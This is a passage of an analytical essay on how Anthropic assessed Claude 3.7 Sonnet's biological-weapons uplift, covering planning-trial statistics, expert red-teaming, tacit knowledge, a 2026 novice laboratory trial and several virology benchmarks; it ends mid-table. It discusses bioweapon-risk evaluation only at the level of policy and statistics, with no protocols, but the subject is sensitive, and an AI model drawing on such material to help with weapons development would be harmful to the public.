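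The "±" is most naturally read as the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary, and this reading fits the 91% score well. It could also be the standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is, or the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The standard error can be ruled out if the groups had at least eight members and scores run from 0 to 100. With eight people, a standard error of 21 points implies a standard deviation of about 59, but the largest possible is about 53, when half score 0 and half score 100.

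The uncertainty of a ratio is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√[ (9/24)² / *n* + (21/50)² / *n* ]

for Sepal's participants. Each fraction is a standard deviation divided by its average. With ten people per group this gives about 0.178. The logarithm of the ratio itself (50/24, or 2.08) is 0.734. Going 1.96 standard errors up and down gives a range from 0.385 to 1.083, and converting back gives an uplift between roughly 1.5x and 3.0x. The 95% ranges for other assumptions are:

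| Assumption | Sepal | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| ± is a standard deviation, 10 people per group | 1.47x to 2.95x | 1.56x to 2.85x |
| ± is a standard deviation, 20 people per group | 1.63x to 2.67x | 1.71x to 2.61x |
| ± is a 95% margin, any group size | 1.19x to 3.66x | 1.30x to 3.43x |

None of these ranges comes from Anthropic, and the method is approximate for groups this small, where the true ranges are slightly wider.

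With ten people per group, neither pool on its own excludes an uplift of 2.8x, although each comes close. With twenty, both exclude it. If the true uplift was the same in both pools, combining them with ten people per group narrows the range to about 1.7x to 2.6x, which is below the 2.8x limit. If "±" instead means a 95% margin, the combined range reaches about 3.0x and includes 2.8x.

Under the most likely reading, chance alone probably does not explain why the result fell below 2.8x, but the margin is small. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by publishing the number of participants.

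All the ranges exclude 1x (no uplift), so under every assumption in the table, people wrote better plans with the model than without it, at least as Deloitte marked them. The trials are much better evidence that the model helped than that it helped by less than 2.8x.

### Scores and chances of success

Anthropic's 2.1x is a ratio of scores, and the statistical ranges describe how well the trials measured it. The risk, however, depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anthropic defined its limits for a real-world trial, which would naturally count successes. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* covers a laboratory trial of this kind by the group Active Site. In that trial, 5.2% of the novices with a language model succeeded, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, so the ratio of the two results compares chances of success.

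The ratio between average scores depends on how the rubric assigns points. Suppose 10 of the rubric's 100 points go to things every participant gets right. If Deloitte dropped those points, the plans would be no better or worse, but Sepal's averages would fall from 24 and 50 points to 14 and 40, and the ratio would rise from 2.1x to 2.9x, which is over the limit. Counting successful plans avoids this problem, because changing the rubric doesn't change whether a plan works.

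In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported that Deloitte had updated the rubric, which put the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.53x. Anthropic did not explain what Deloitte had changed, but the wording suggests that Deloitte re-marked the original plans. The new figure is further from the limit, so it supports the decision Anthropic had already made. But the drop from 2.1x to 1.53x is proportionally slightly larger than the gap between 2.1x and the 2.8x limit, so a change in marking can apparently move the result by as much as the entire margin. Anthropic kept the limits at 5x and 2.8x, although there is no reason to expect the same limits to suit both rubrics.

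Even with a perfect rubric, the ratio of two scores could be far from the ratio of the chances of success. If a plan has three key steps that must all be right, and an average score of 24% means a 24% chance of getting each step right, the chance of getting all three right is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. At 50% per step, it is 12.5%. The score has roughly doubled, but the chance of success is nine times as high, far beyond Anthropic's mark for significant additional risk.

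This example is invented and assumes that the steps are independent. Different assumptions can lead to the opposite result. If everybody gets one bottleneck step wrong, with or without the model, the chance of success is zero in both groups, however much their scores differ. The 2.1x figure is consistent with either case.

The critical failures bear directly on success, and every plan contained at least one, so the second case describes the trials better than the first. The strength of this evidence again depends on the number of participants. If ten people in each pool had the model, then none of 20 wrote a sound plan. But if 14% of all such people could write one with the model's help, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 20 would fail. The result therefore excludes only shares above roughly 14%. In GovAI's risk model, raising the share of capable people by 10 percentage points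 was enough to increase the yearly risk almost sevenfold. However, that model is about people who can actually make a pathogen, and far fewer people can do that than can describe it correctly on paper.

Anthropic did not treat critical failures as decisive, at least in the trial for its next models. Every participant's plan in that trial also had critical failures, so none would have worked. Anthropic still could not rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, because its uplift of 2.53x, a ratio of scores, was too close to the limit.

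## Expert red-teaming and the question of hands-on skill

In the planning trials, Deloitte graded finished plans. Anthropic also had domain experts from the firm do expert red-teaming, which meant questioning the model about weapons development and judging how much it could help with misuse. Over three days, the experts tried various scenarios involving bacteria and viruses on both the standard model and a helpful-only version.

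The experts wrote a detailed report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would "meaningfully increase risk", and Anthropic set no passing score. A written judgement suits a conversation because an expert can press the model on a vague answer or notice a confident mistake, and neither is easy to score. But it is harder for outsiders to check than a score. Anthropic published only a short summary of the report, so readers can't tell how many experts took part, how many critical failures they counted, or how much more the helpful-only version revealed than the standard one.

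According to Anthropic, the results suggested that the model did not have abilities "warranting ASL-3 protections". The experts found it sometimes more accurate and relevant than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (labeled "new"). Some noted marked improvement in its knowledge of certain parts of the process of making a weapon. Others thought it had too many critical failures to complete the whole process.

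Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), a post from the following month, called these conclusions "mixed". They may not conflict, because a model can know much more than its predecessor about one step and still make a mistake at another that ruins the attempt. Some experts were describing how the model had changed and others how far it still had to go, and the release decision depended mainly on the latter.

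In the same post, Anthropic judged that its models "cannot reliably guide" a novice through the key practical steps. This is a weaker claim than it may seem, because a model that got one novice in fifty through those steps would not be reliable but could still add a lot of risk if enough people tried.

Deloitte also graded the planning trials and helped develop the long virology tasks and collect the expert scores for another virology test. That gave Anthropic graders who knew the material well. But if the firm's specialists were too strict or too lenient about what counts as a critical failure, the red-teaming and the planning trials would be wrong in the same direction. The two results therefore support each other less than results from unconnected experts would.

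### The argument from critical failures

Anthropic acknowledged in the card that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice on key steps and made fewer mistakes in critical ones. It still concluded that the total uplift was limited, because the model made several critical errors. The argument has four premises:

1. Acquiring and using a biological weapon takes a long chain of steps.
2. A critical failure at any one step defeats the whole attempt.
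3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made critical failures, both under expert questioning and in the plans that people wrote with its help.
4. The person using the model does not find and repair those failures in some other way.

If all four are true, the model can't enable that person to build a working weapon, however good its other advice is. Anthropic made the first three points in the card but not the fourth, which the argument needs.

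The chain itself is hard to dispute, although a person who fails at a step with one method may succeed with another. A critical failure defeats the attempt by definition, and the experts saw the model still make such failures, if only over three days. The argument is weakest on whether people can repair these failures. Anthropic reported that some of the experts thought the number of critical failures was too high for success. If a single one always ruined the attempt, the number would not matter, so their comment hints that people can fix some of them.

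Someone with a flawed plan could turn to a search engine, a textbook, a friend with laboratory training or another model. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* covers a test of practical troubleshooting on which almost every model beat virologists with doctorates. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 33.6% of the questions right, so a model can be better than an expert at troubleshooting and still be wrong about two times in three. Asking the model that made the plan may help even less, since it may repeat its own mistake.

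As an invented example, suppose one person has a one-in-three chance of finding and repairing each critical error in a plan, another has an 80% chance, and each repair is independent. With one error, their chances of ending up with a sound plan are 33% and 80%. With three errors, they are about 4% and 51%, and with eight, about 0.02% and 17%. The argument is strong for a novice with a plan full of errors and weak for a capable person with only one or two to fix. Without the number of critical errors, outsiders can't tell where Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls between these cases.

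The CBRN threshold concerns people with basic technical training, who are the least likely to notice a fatal mistake. That is a good reason to accept the argument for Anthropic's purpose. People with more training can fix more mistakes, but they also have less to learn from the model. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research.

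The harder case is somebody with intermediate skill, such as a biologist from a neighbouring field who can work in a laboratory but does not know this particular process. That person might both need the model's advice and be able to correct it. Anthropic published no separate result for such people. It worded the same finding more cautiously in the system card for its next models, writing, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, that the models' critical errors would have prevented real-world success "for many actors". The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card does not include that qualification.

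### How much of the skill is in the hands

Even a plan without a critical failure needs somebody to carry it out, which may require tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Anthropic left the importance of this skill open in the card. Most of the experts it surveyed thought tacit knowledge mattered, but some suggested that people overstate the barrier, and Anthropic was "not entirely sure" how laboratory skill compares with knowledge.

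How much tacit knowledge matters affects how to read the other biology results. Anthropic gave the need for it as one reason near-expert scores on automated tests might not translate into real ability. Hands-on skill was also one of its reasons for calling the uplift limit in written trials conservative. If tacit knowledge is a small barrier, both reasons are much weaker.

Anthropic later explained that the term includes both skills that are difficult to put into words, such as reading the subtle visual signs of how a reaction is going, and received wisdom that nobody wrote into the protocol. A model can supply received wisdom if enough people have discussed it in the training data. It can describe a visual sign, but the user still has to learn to recognize it.

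People disagree about whether the tests cover tacit knowledge. Anthropic wrote that standard biology benchmarks do not, while Epoch AI points out that the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic also ran, explicitly targets it. The disagreement may arise because a written test can measure unwritten know-how but not whether somebody can keep a cell culture free of contamination.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the fullest case that the barrier is overstated, in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify the factors that make such technical projects succeed, and argue that a language model can put those factors into words. They then questioned three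 models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a virus. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users to a biological weapon.

If they are right, Anthropic's verdict was wrong for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probably for its predecessor too, since the two did about equally well on most of the biology tests. But their evidence does not settle the dispute over tacit knowledge. Chemical synthesis does not require keeping living cells healthy, and one man's success reveals little about how many others tried and failed. The conversations show that a model can give correct instructions, but people who believe in the tacit-knowledge barrier can accept that and still doubt that a novice could follow them.

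Brent and McKelvey also argue that existing benchmarks overlook the help that models give to people who are already skilled. This objection is stronger because it holds even if novices face a high barrier. But it applies to the choice of threshold, not to Anthropic's finding that the model was below it.

Other evidence for their side is only suggestive. Harvard's Belfer Center considers it a near-term risk that language models will substitute for tacit knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire. In a 2024 laboratory trial, Anthropic compared participants who had a version of Claude with others who had only the internet. The model made no detectable difference, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may matter less than many people think. This evidence is weak, because the trial had only eight participants and used fairly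 basic protocols.

Abi Olvera argues the opposite in *Tacit Knowledge*, saying that delicate laboratory work depends on muscle and sense memory, which people acquire from a mentor at the bench and not from reading. Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs and her co-authors are also sceptical of the danger, but for a different reason. They reviewed the research on AI and biological risk, found much of it speculative or methodologically immature, and concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. Neither side had a sizeable experiment in which novices did the physical work.

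### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Active Site trial. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and language models, and the other 76 had the internet alone.

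The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They worked independently on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They received objectives but no protocols, had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. For the group without models, the researchers blocked AI summaries in search engines, which brings the comparison closer to the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's policy.

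The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with access to models did so, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

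The interval is this wide because only nine people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Both pairs of figures imply a little more than a doubling, about what Anthropic measured in its planning trials. The laboratory trial did not find a doubling, but by the researchers' own calculation, it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

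Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to the models, and people with models did better on four of the five. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of people without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis designed after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

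Neither Anthropic's 2024 pilot nor this trial showed a clear effect. Almost everyone succeeded in the pilot and almost no one completed the core sequence in the later trial, so there was little room for a difference to appear in either. There was more room in cell culture, where about half the control group succeeded, and there the models seem to have helped.

The trial also gives evidence on both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Assembling DNA proved much harder, partly because of wrong information, as the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea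 that people learn bench work best by watching it.

These results also bear on whether users can correct a model's mistakes. Participants with access to a model ordered their first materials sooner than the others but ordered the right ones about equally often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. These findings are evidence for the unstated premise in Anthropic's argument that users cannot correct such mistakes, at least for the kind of person the threshold describes.

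The trial applies only indirectly to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the Anthropic models that the researchers listed were the newer Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series. Participants could use these alongside models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without safety classifiers. In Anthropic's planning trials, people did better with Claude Opus 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If novices got no large benefit from the stronger models, they probably would not have benefited much from the weaker one. That supports the ASL-2 decision, though only in hindsight, because the trial began four months after the release.

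The top of the interval is also just below 2.8x, the uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable in a "real-world" trial. The study is closer to what Anthropic meant by that limit than a ratio of plan scores is, but the comparison is still loose. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. Participants had eight weeks, while Anthropic's policy assumes an attacker could have up to a year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

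Models help novices much more with digital tasks than with laboratory work. In a study by the data company Scale AI, non-experts with language models beat an internet-only group on nearly all tasks and outscored domain experts on several benchmarks. Some tasks took up to 13 hours, but all of the work was digital. The difference between these results and the laboratory results is a good reason not to treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet's high scores on biology questions as a measure of what a novice could do with it in a laboratory.

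### Testing by governments and other outsiders

Before the release, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet under voluntary agreements, in the areas that the Responsible Scaling Policy covers. Anthropic still decided on the safeguards. It reported that the testing improved its understanding of the model's national security-related abilities, and that it used the institutes' analysis in choosing the safety level. The system card does not describe the institutes' tests or findings.

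Anthropic also sent its capabilities report to both institutes and to METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, for feedback. It shares its complete assessment, including the thresholds and results it considers too sensitive to publish, with its red-teaming and pre-deployment testing partners, so some outsiders could have noticed a badly chosen threshold or a misread result. This is a real check on the company, but the public can't tell how much it achieved because the card doesn't include the feedback or any changes Anthropic made in response.

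The nuclear and radiological work is even more secret. Anthropic has had a formal partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) since February 2024. Government staff question Claude themselves in a classified environment because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive. Anthropic does not publish the results. The card refers to tests of Anthropic's "AI models" in general and does not include the NNSA's conclusions about Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

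The secrecy is easier to justify here than for the uplift limits in the planning trials, because even a list of questions the model answered well could help someone build a weapon. The NNSA also has expertise that Anthropic lacks and no commercial interest in the release.

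## The virology tasks and knowledge tests, and what they could not rule out

People worked with the model in the planning trials and the expert red-teaming. In the card's other four biology tests, the model worked alone, and Anthropic compared its scores with fixed cutoffs or with human experts' scores. Most tests of this kind can show only that a model is below a threshold. Tests that can show a model has crossed one are harder to build and usually need human participants, as Anthropic explained in its next system card. By early 2025, Claude answered biology questions so well that only one of the four tests, a set of questions about weapons, still gave a clear reason to rule out ASL-3.

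### The long-form virology tasks

Anthropic developed the virology tasks with Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. The model works as an agent, using tools over multiple steps, and has to complete a process that approximates the full route to acquiring a virus. The process has 13 subtasks, divided between workflow design and laboratory protocols. The model plans and writes instructions but handles no materials. Of the four tests, the virology tasks come closest to Anthropic's threat model.

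Anthropic divided the possible scores into three zones:

- below 50%, the test rules ASL-3 out;
- above 80%, it rules ASL-3 in;
- between those lines, Anthropic has to evaluate the model further.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, about two-thirds of the way from the lower threshold to the upper one. Anthropic said it used "the most conservative approach" to scoring but did not describe it. In safety testing, that normally means the method that makes the model look most capable. For its next models, Anthropic reported scores on these tasks that drew on five attempts. If it did something similar here, a typical single attempt would have scored lower.

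The 69.7% score is hard to interpret because Anthropic requires all 13 subtasks to be right for success. The score is presumably an average over subtasks, since the question would hardly still be open if the model had finished the entire process in 70% of its attempts. If the model got each subtask right 69.7% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 13 right in 0.697¹³ of its attempts, or about 0.9%. At the 80% threshold, it would get all 13 right in 5.5% of its attempts, and it would need about 95% on each subtask to succeed half the time.

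Suppose instead that the model always gets the same nine subtasks right and always fails the other four. It would never complete the process, but a person who could fix those four steps would have a complete plan. Anthropic published no results for individual subtasks, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. It also did not explain why it set the thresholds at 50% and 80%.

The system card also gave no score for people attempting the tasks without a model. The Scale AI study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), offers a rough substitute. It included a test called Long-Form Virology, which may differ from Anthropic's version. People with only the internet averaged 58.2% on it and people with language models 53.4%, which the researchers treated as statistically similar. It was the only one of their eight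 benchmarks on which access to models did not help. They suspected this was because they had given every participant the key published paper, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions.

Even so, novices without AI scored in what would be Anthropic's middle zone. If the two tests are similar, a score in that zone is weaker evidence of added danger than it seems, because the Responsible Scaling Policy concerns what a model adds to the tools people already had.

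Anthropic's later testing also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet lower. By May 2025 Anthropic had two versions of the tasks, on which Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic described this as slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the older model must have scored below those figures. Anthropic did not comment on the difference from 69.7%, but new tasks or new scoring would explain it. On the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been under the rule-out line. These lower scores support the ASL-2 decision in hindsight, and they suggest that the original figure could easily have been ten points higher or lower on a slightly different test.

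### What "cannot conclusively rule out" means

Anthropic wrote of the score that "this evaluation alone cannot conclusively rule out ASL-3", and that it could not conclusively rule ASL-3 in either. Anthropic therefore could not cite the virology tasks as a reason to keep the model at ASL-2 and, by its own definition of the middle zone, needed more evidence from other sources.

It did not require Anthropic to apply ASL-3 safeguards, because the policy weighs all the evidence together. The later statement about Claude Opus 4, by contrast, was about the whole model.

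A critic could object that this requires too little of Anthropic when a score falls in the middle zone. Anthropic did not name any further test that it ran because of the 69.7% score. The planning trials, the red-teaming and the other questions were already part of its standard set, so "additional evaluation" may have meant only consulting results it would have had anyway. If that is enough, a score of 79% has the same consequences as a score of 51%.

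The objection is a fair criticism of the rule, but it is less persuasive against the verdict, because a test with human participants can reasonably settle a question that an automated one leaves open. However, the planning trials also had a narrow margin, so Anthropic was using one fairly close result to resolve another.

### The virology questions

Anthropic's "multimodal virology" test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that TIME covered. Questions combine text with images, and the model must judge several statements. Anthropic used the hardest format, in which the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. SecureBio had not yet made the test public, but the major developers shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so they could all track the same ability.

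All-or-nothing marking explains why the human scores are so low. According to Epoch AI, SecureBio's paper gives an average of 22.1% for expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas. On a question with five statements, someone guessing at random gets every statement right one time in 32, or about 3%. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right about 22% of the time, so the experts' average is compatible with being right about most individual statements.

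Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and both beat the human baseline. Anthropic plotted the new model's score but didn't state it in the text. SecureBio reported 33.6% for the older model, so the new one probably got about a third of the questions right, although Anthropic may have prompted the models differently. Claude had scored below the experts only a year earlier, as Anthropic pointed out the following month.

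Anthropic set its threshold above the human baseline. Anthropic and Deloitte had collected their own expert scores for a subset of the questions and found that the experts did well only within their specialities. Anthropic therefore required "consistent expert-level performance across all subdomains", which would mean a model had broader expertise than any individual expert. It did not say whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had met this threshold.

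The average score doesn't show whether the model beat experts in every subdomain. Suppose experts score 22% in each of five equally large subdomains, and a model scores 50%, 45%, 40%, 20% and 15%. The model averages 34% but misses the threshold because it falls short of the experts in two subdomains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had a profile like this, or it may have beaten the experts in every subdomain. In the second case, it reached the threshold Anthropic had set for this test, and Anthropic should have said so in the card.

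In its next system card, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a simpler one, meeting or exceeding the 22.1% average, without giving a reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already met the new threshold, and Anthropic described the test as saturated because even that model exceeded the human baseline.

Epoch AI thought that calling the virology test saturated was probably a mistake. The highest score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, and Epoch AI considered it implausible that faulty questions accounted for the rest of the marks. Anthropic seems to call a test saturated when it can no longer give a reason to keep a model at ASL-2, while Epoch AI seems to mean that models have little room left to improve on it. The virology test was saturated only in Anthropic's sense, and it could still show which of two models was stronger.

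Epoch AI considers this test much more informative than the other common biology benchmarks because its questions target unwritten practical know-how, and thinks that a model outscoring expert virologists on it lends some credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, draws a more limited conclusion. Because the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, a high score shows knowledge relevant to the risk but does not show that a model could help with misuse from beginning to end. The report also gives an expert average of 21.1% on the questions without images, almost the same as on the full test, so the images are probably not what makes the test hard for people.

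There is evidence that people who lack this knowledge can get it from language models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models scored 27.7% on the virology test, against 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices with only the internet, which was little better than guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of several models they could use. Only ten people answered the written tests, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. The effect is large, but the novices were answering exam questions that somebody else had framed, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

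### The weapons-knowledge questions

The weapons-knowledge test directly covers the subject that the virology test avoids, with 33 expert-written questions on specific steps in making biological weapons. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic collected answers from novices with science or engineering degrees, people with a degree in the relevant field, and experts with a doctorate in it. Outside specialists graded the answers by hand, using a separate rubric for each question.

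Anthropic's threshold was matching or exceeding the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27 of 33. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the experts on 17, similar to its predecessor. Of the four tests, this one most clearly rules out the capability being tested.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of ten questions. If the model could match the experts on 27 of 33 questions, and each question were an independent draw, it would score 17 or lower less than once in ten thousand attempts. Anthropic acknowledged that hand grading adds noise, and in May 2025 it reported a score of 18 of 33 for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), but a difference of one question does not change the result. Consistently harsh grading would be a bigger problem, because repeating the test with the same graders would not reveal the bias.

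The threshold and the published score are also worded slightly differently. The threshold counts questions on which the model matches *or* exceeds the experts, while the score counts only those on which it did better. Any ties would bring the model closer to 27, and Anthropic did not say how many there were.

A model that wins 17 of 33 comparisons with experts is roughly as knowledgeable as an expert across the whole set, since two equally good experts would each beat the other about half the time. That estimate depends on how Anthropic combined several experts' answers into one standard. The people described in the CBRN threshold have basic technical training, so an adviser with expert-level knowledge could teach them a great deal.

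The best argument for demanding more than parity with experts is that the work involves a chain of steps. A model that beats experts at half the steps and does worse at the others leaves its user with gaps, and one gap can ruin the attempt. But an answer can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough to act on, and the comparison with experts shows only which answer was better, not whether the model's would have worked.

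Claude Opus 4 later matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result, answering 17 of the 33 questions better than the experts, although people did much better with Claude Opus 4 in the planning trials. The one knowledge test that clearly supported keeping Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2 therefore gave equal support to ASL-2 for a model that Anthropic decided it could not clear. Either Claude Opus 4 had improved at things other than answering these questions, or the test was too noisy to detect its progress. In both cases, a low score is weaker reassurance than its distance from 27 suggests.

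Another assumption probably makes the test stricter. Anthropic treated the model as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice", as if a person using it would benefit from everything it knows. Zhang and colleagues found that people often benefit much less. On LAB-Bench, language models alone scored 60.5%, while novices using them scored 42.2%. But novices using models matched the average model on a test about human pathogens, and they outscored the best model, 27.8% to 21.1%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very difficult questions. Still, for most biology questions, testing the model alone seems to overstate how well a novice using it would do.

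### LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench comes from the research organisation FutureHouse, which published it with human scores for comparison. Anthropic used four of the benchmark's tasks (figures, protocols, sequences and cloning) and would have considered the threshold reached if a model performed at or above the human level on all four.

After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic considered the benchmark saturated and dropped it as a way to rule ASL-3 out.

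In March 2025 Anthropic reported that on LAB-Bench the model beat the experts at cloning, was approaching them on protocols and sequences, and remained worse at interpreting figures. Strictly speaking, the figure result meant that the model had not reached the threshold. Anthropic made the more cautious choice not to use this to count LAB-Bench in favour of ASL-2.

Relaxing the LAB-Bench rule was also sensible, because a threshold that requires success on all four tasks clears a model that fails only the least relevant one. Someone following a laboratory procedure can read a chart themselves, so a model's poor figure reading does little to limit the help it could give with everything else. Claude Opus 4 later matched or beat the human baseline on the other three tasks but was still far below it on figures. A literal reading of the rule would have cleared that model too.

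The tests may also have understated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's abilities because it had no search or bioinformatics tools. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* quotes FutureHouse's caution that its human participants could use tools while the models could not. A model that nearly matches people under those conditions might outperform them if it had the same tools.

High scores on LAB-Bench probably exaggerate how useful a model is in practice. FutureHouse made the protocol questions by inserting errors into published protocols. Epoch AI doubts that these resemble the errors people really make, and notes that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The benchmark's successor, *LABBench2* (2026), replaced multiple choice with open answers and added more realistic tasks, such as finding a source or reading a file. The accuracy of the models tested fell by between 26% and 46%,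 so part of their apparent expertise on the original benchmark depended on seeing the correct answer among the options.

### Why a high score settles so little

A knowledge test checks for something a model needs in order to be dangerous. A model that can't answer questions about virology can't talk a novice through growing a virus, so a low score is close to decisive evidence that it lacks this ability, provided the testers tried hard to bring out what it knows. A high score shows that lack of knowledge isn't an obstacle, but the other obstacles remain. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* calls this a "weird one-directionality", and Epoch AI similarly considers poor results reassuring and good ones "highly ambiguous".

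Failing a test can be much stronger evidence than passing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, that 95% of dangerous models pass a certain test, and that 70% of harmless ones also pass because models in general have become good at biology. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to 4%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 25%. A pass would have been much more informative a few years earlier, when fewer harmless models could have passed. If only 10% of them could, a pass would raise the chance from 20% to about 70%.

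Tests lose their value quickly for this reason. According to the same essay, the UK AI Security Institute found that language models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A developer can then write a harder test, but at each level somebody can reasonably say that the latest result proves nothing about real weapons. A model that knows facts may be unable to fix a failed experiment, one that can fix an expert's experiment may be unable to teach a beginner, and a beginner who understands the advice may lack the manual skill to follow it.

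The essay warns that this can go on until models pass every test that exists, while decision-makers still consider the evidence too thin to justify expensive precautions. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy partly addresses this, because the company can no longer justify staying at ASL-2 once it runs out of tests that a model fails, even without proof that the model is dangerous. But that only works if the company accepts that it has run out, and with six kinds of biological evidence, at least one nearly always still looks reassuring.

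The essay proposes agreeing in advance on tests so demanding that passing one would clearly justify action. Anthropic's 80% threshold on the virology tasks was an attempt at something like this, but it soon proved inconclusive. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one version of the tasks and 0.72 on the other, and Anthropic still wrote that it had not determined whether the model required ASL-3.

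## How mixed results became an ASL-2 verdict

The Responsible Scaling Policy has no formula for combining test results. When the biology tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave conflicting results, Anthropic's staff had to argue for a verdict in written reports, which two executives then judged. The staff relied mostly on the tests in which people used the model. They argue well that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold, but less convincingly that it was far below it.

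### Who made the case and who judged it

In Anthropic's standard process, the Frontier Red Team tests a model for dangerous abilities and writes the Capability Report. The Alignment Stress Testing team independently reviews and critiques the report. The report and the review then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive.

The assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet started this way, but Anthropic found "complex patterns" in the first results, so the two teams went through several rounds of criticism, revising their analyses and challenging each other's assumptions. They kept collecting evidence as they did so, and also drew on real-world experiments that Anthropic had run earlier. Anthropic then consulted outside experts, whom it did not name, about the final results. After the red team finished its report and the stress-testing team commented on the finished version, the two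 executives decided on ASL-2.

Under the policy, Anthropic normally collects feedback on a Capability Report to improve its methods for next time, but on "high-stakes issues" the executives are likely to ask for it before they decide. They had feedback before deciding on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Anthropic seems to have treated this as a high-stakes decision.

Internal critics can see material that few outsiders can, including the marking rubric, the transcripts and the results that Anthropic withheld. But Anthropic published none of their criticism, only a statement that the stress-testing team "provided its feedback on the final report". Readers can't tell from this whether the critics were persuaded or the executives overruled them.

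The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the final report, but Anthropic did not need their consent. The Responsible Scaling Officer was also responsible for interpreting the policy. Where the wording is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows that officer's judgment or the chief executive's. "Sufficiently" is probably the most important vague word in the rule, so the officer and the chief executive, who had to decide whether the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, could also decide what distance counted as sufficient.

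As checks, the policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and gives some of them a lightly redacted version of each Capability Report. These checks are better at exposing a skipped test or a misreported score than a generous judgment, because a generous judgment breaks no rule.

### The six results side by side

The table sets each biology test against the threshold that Anthropic stated for it.

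| Test | Stated threshold | Result | Effect on ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
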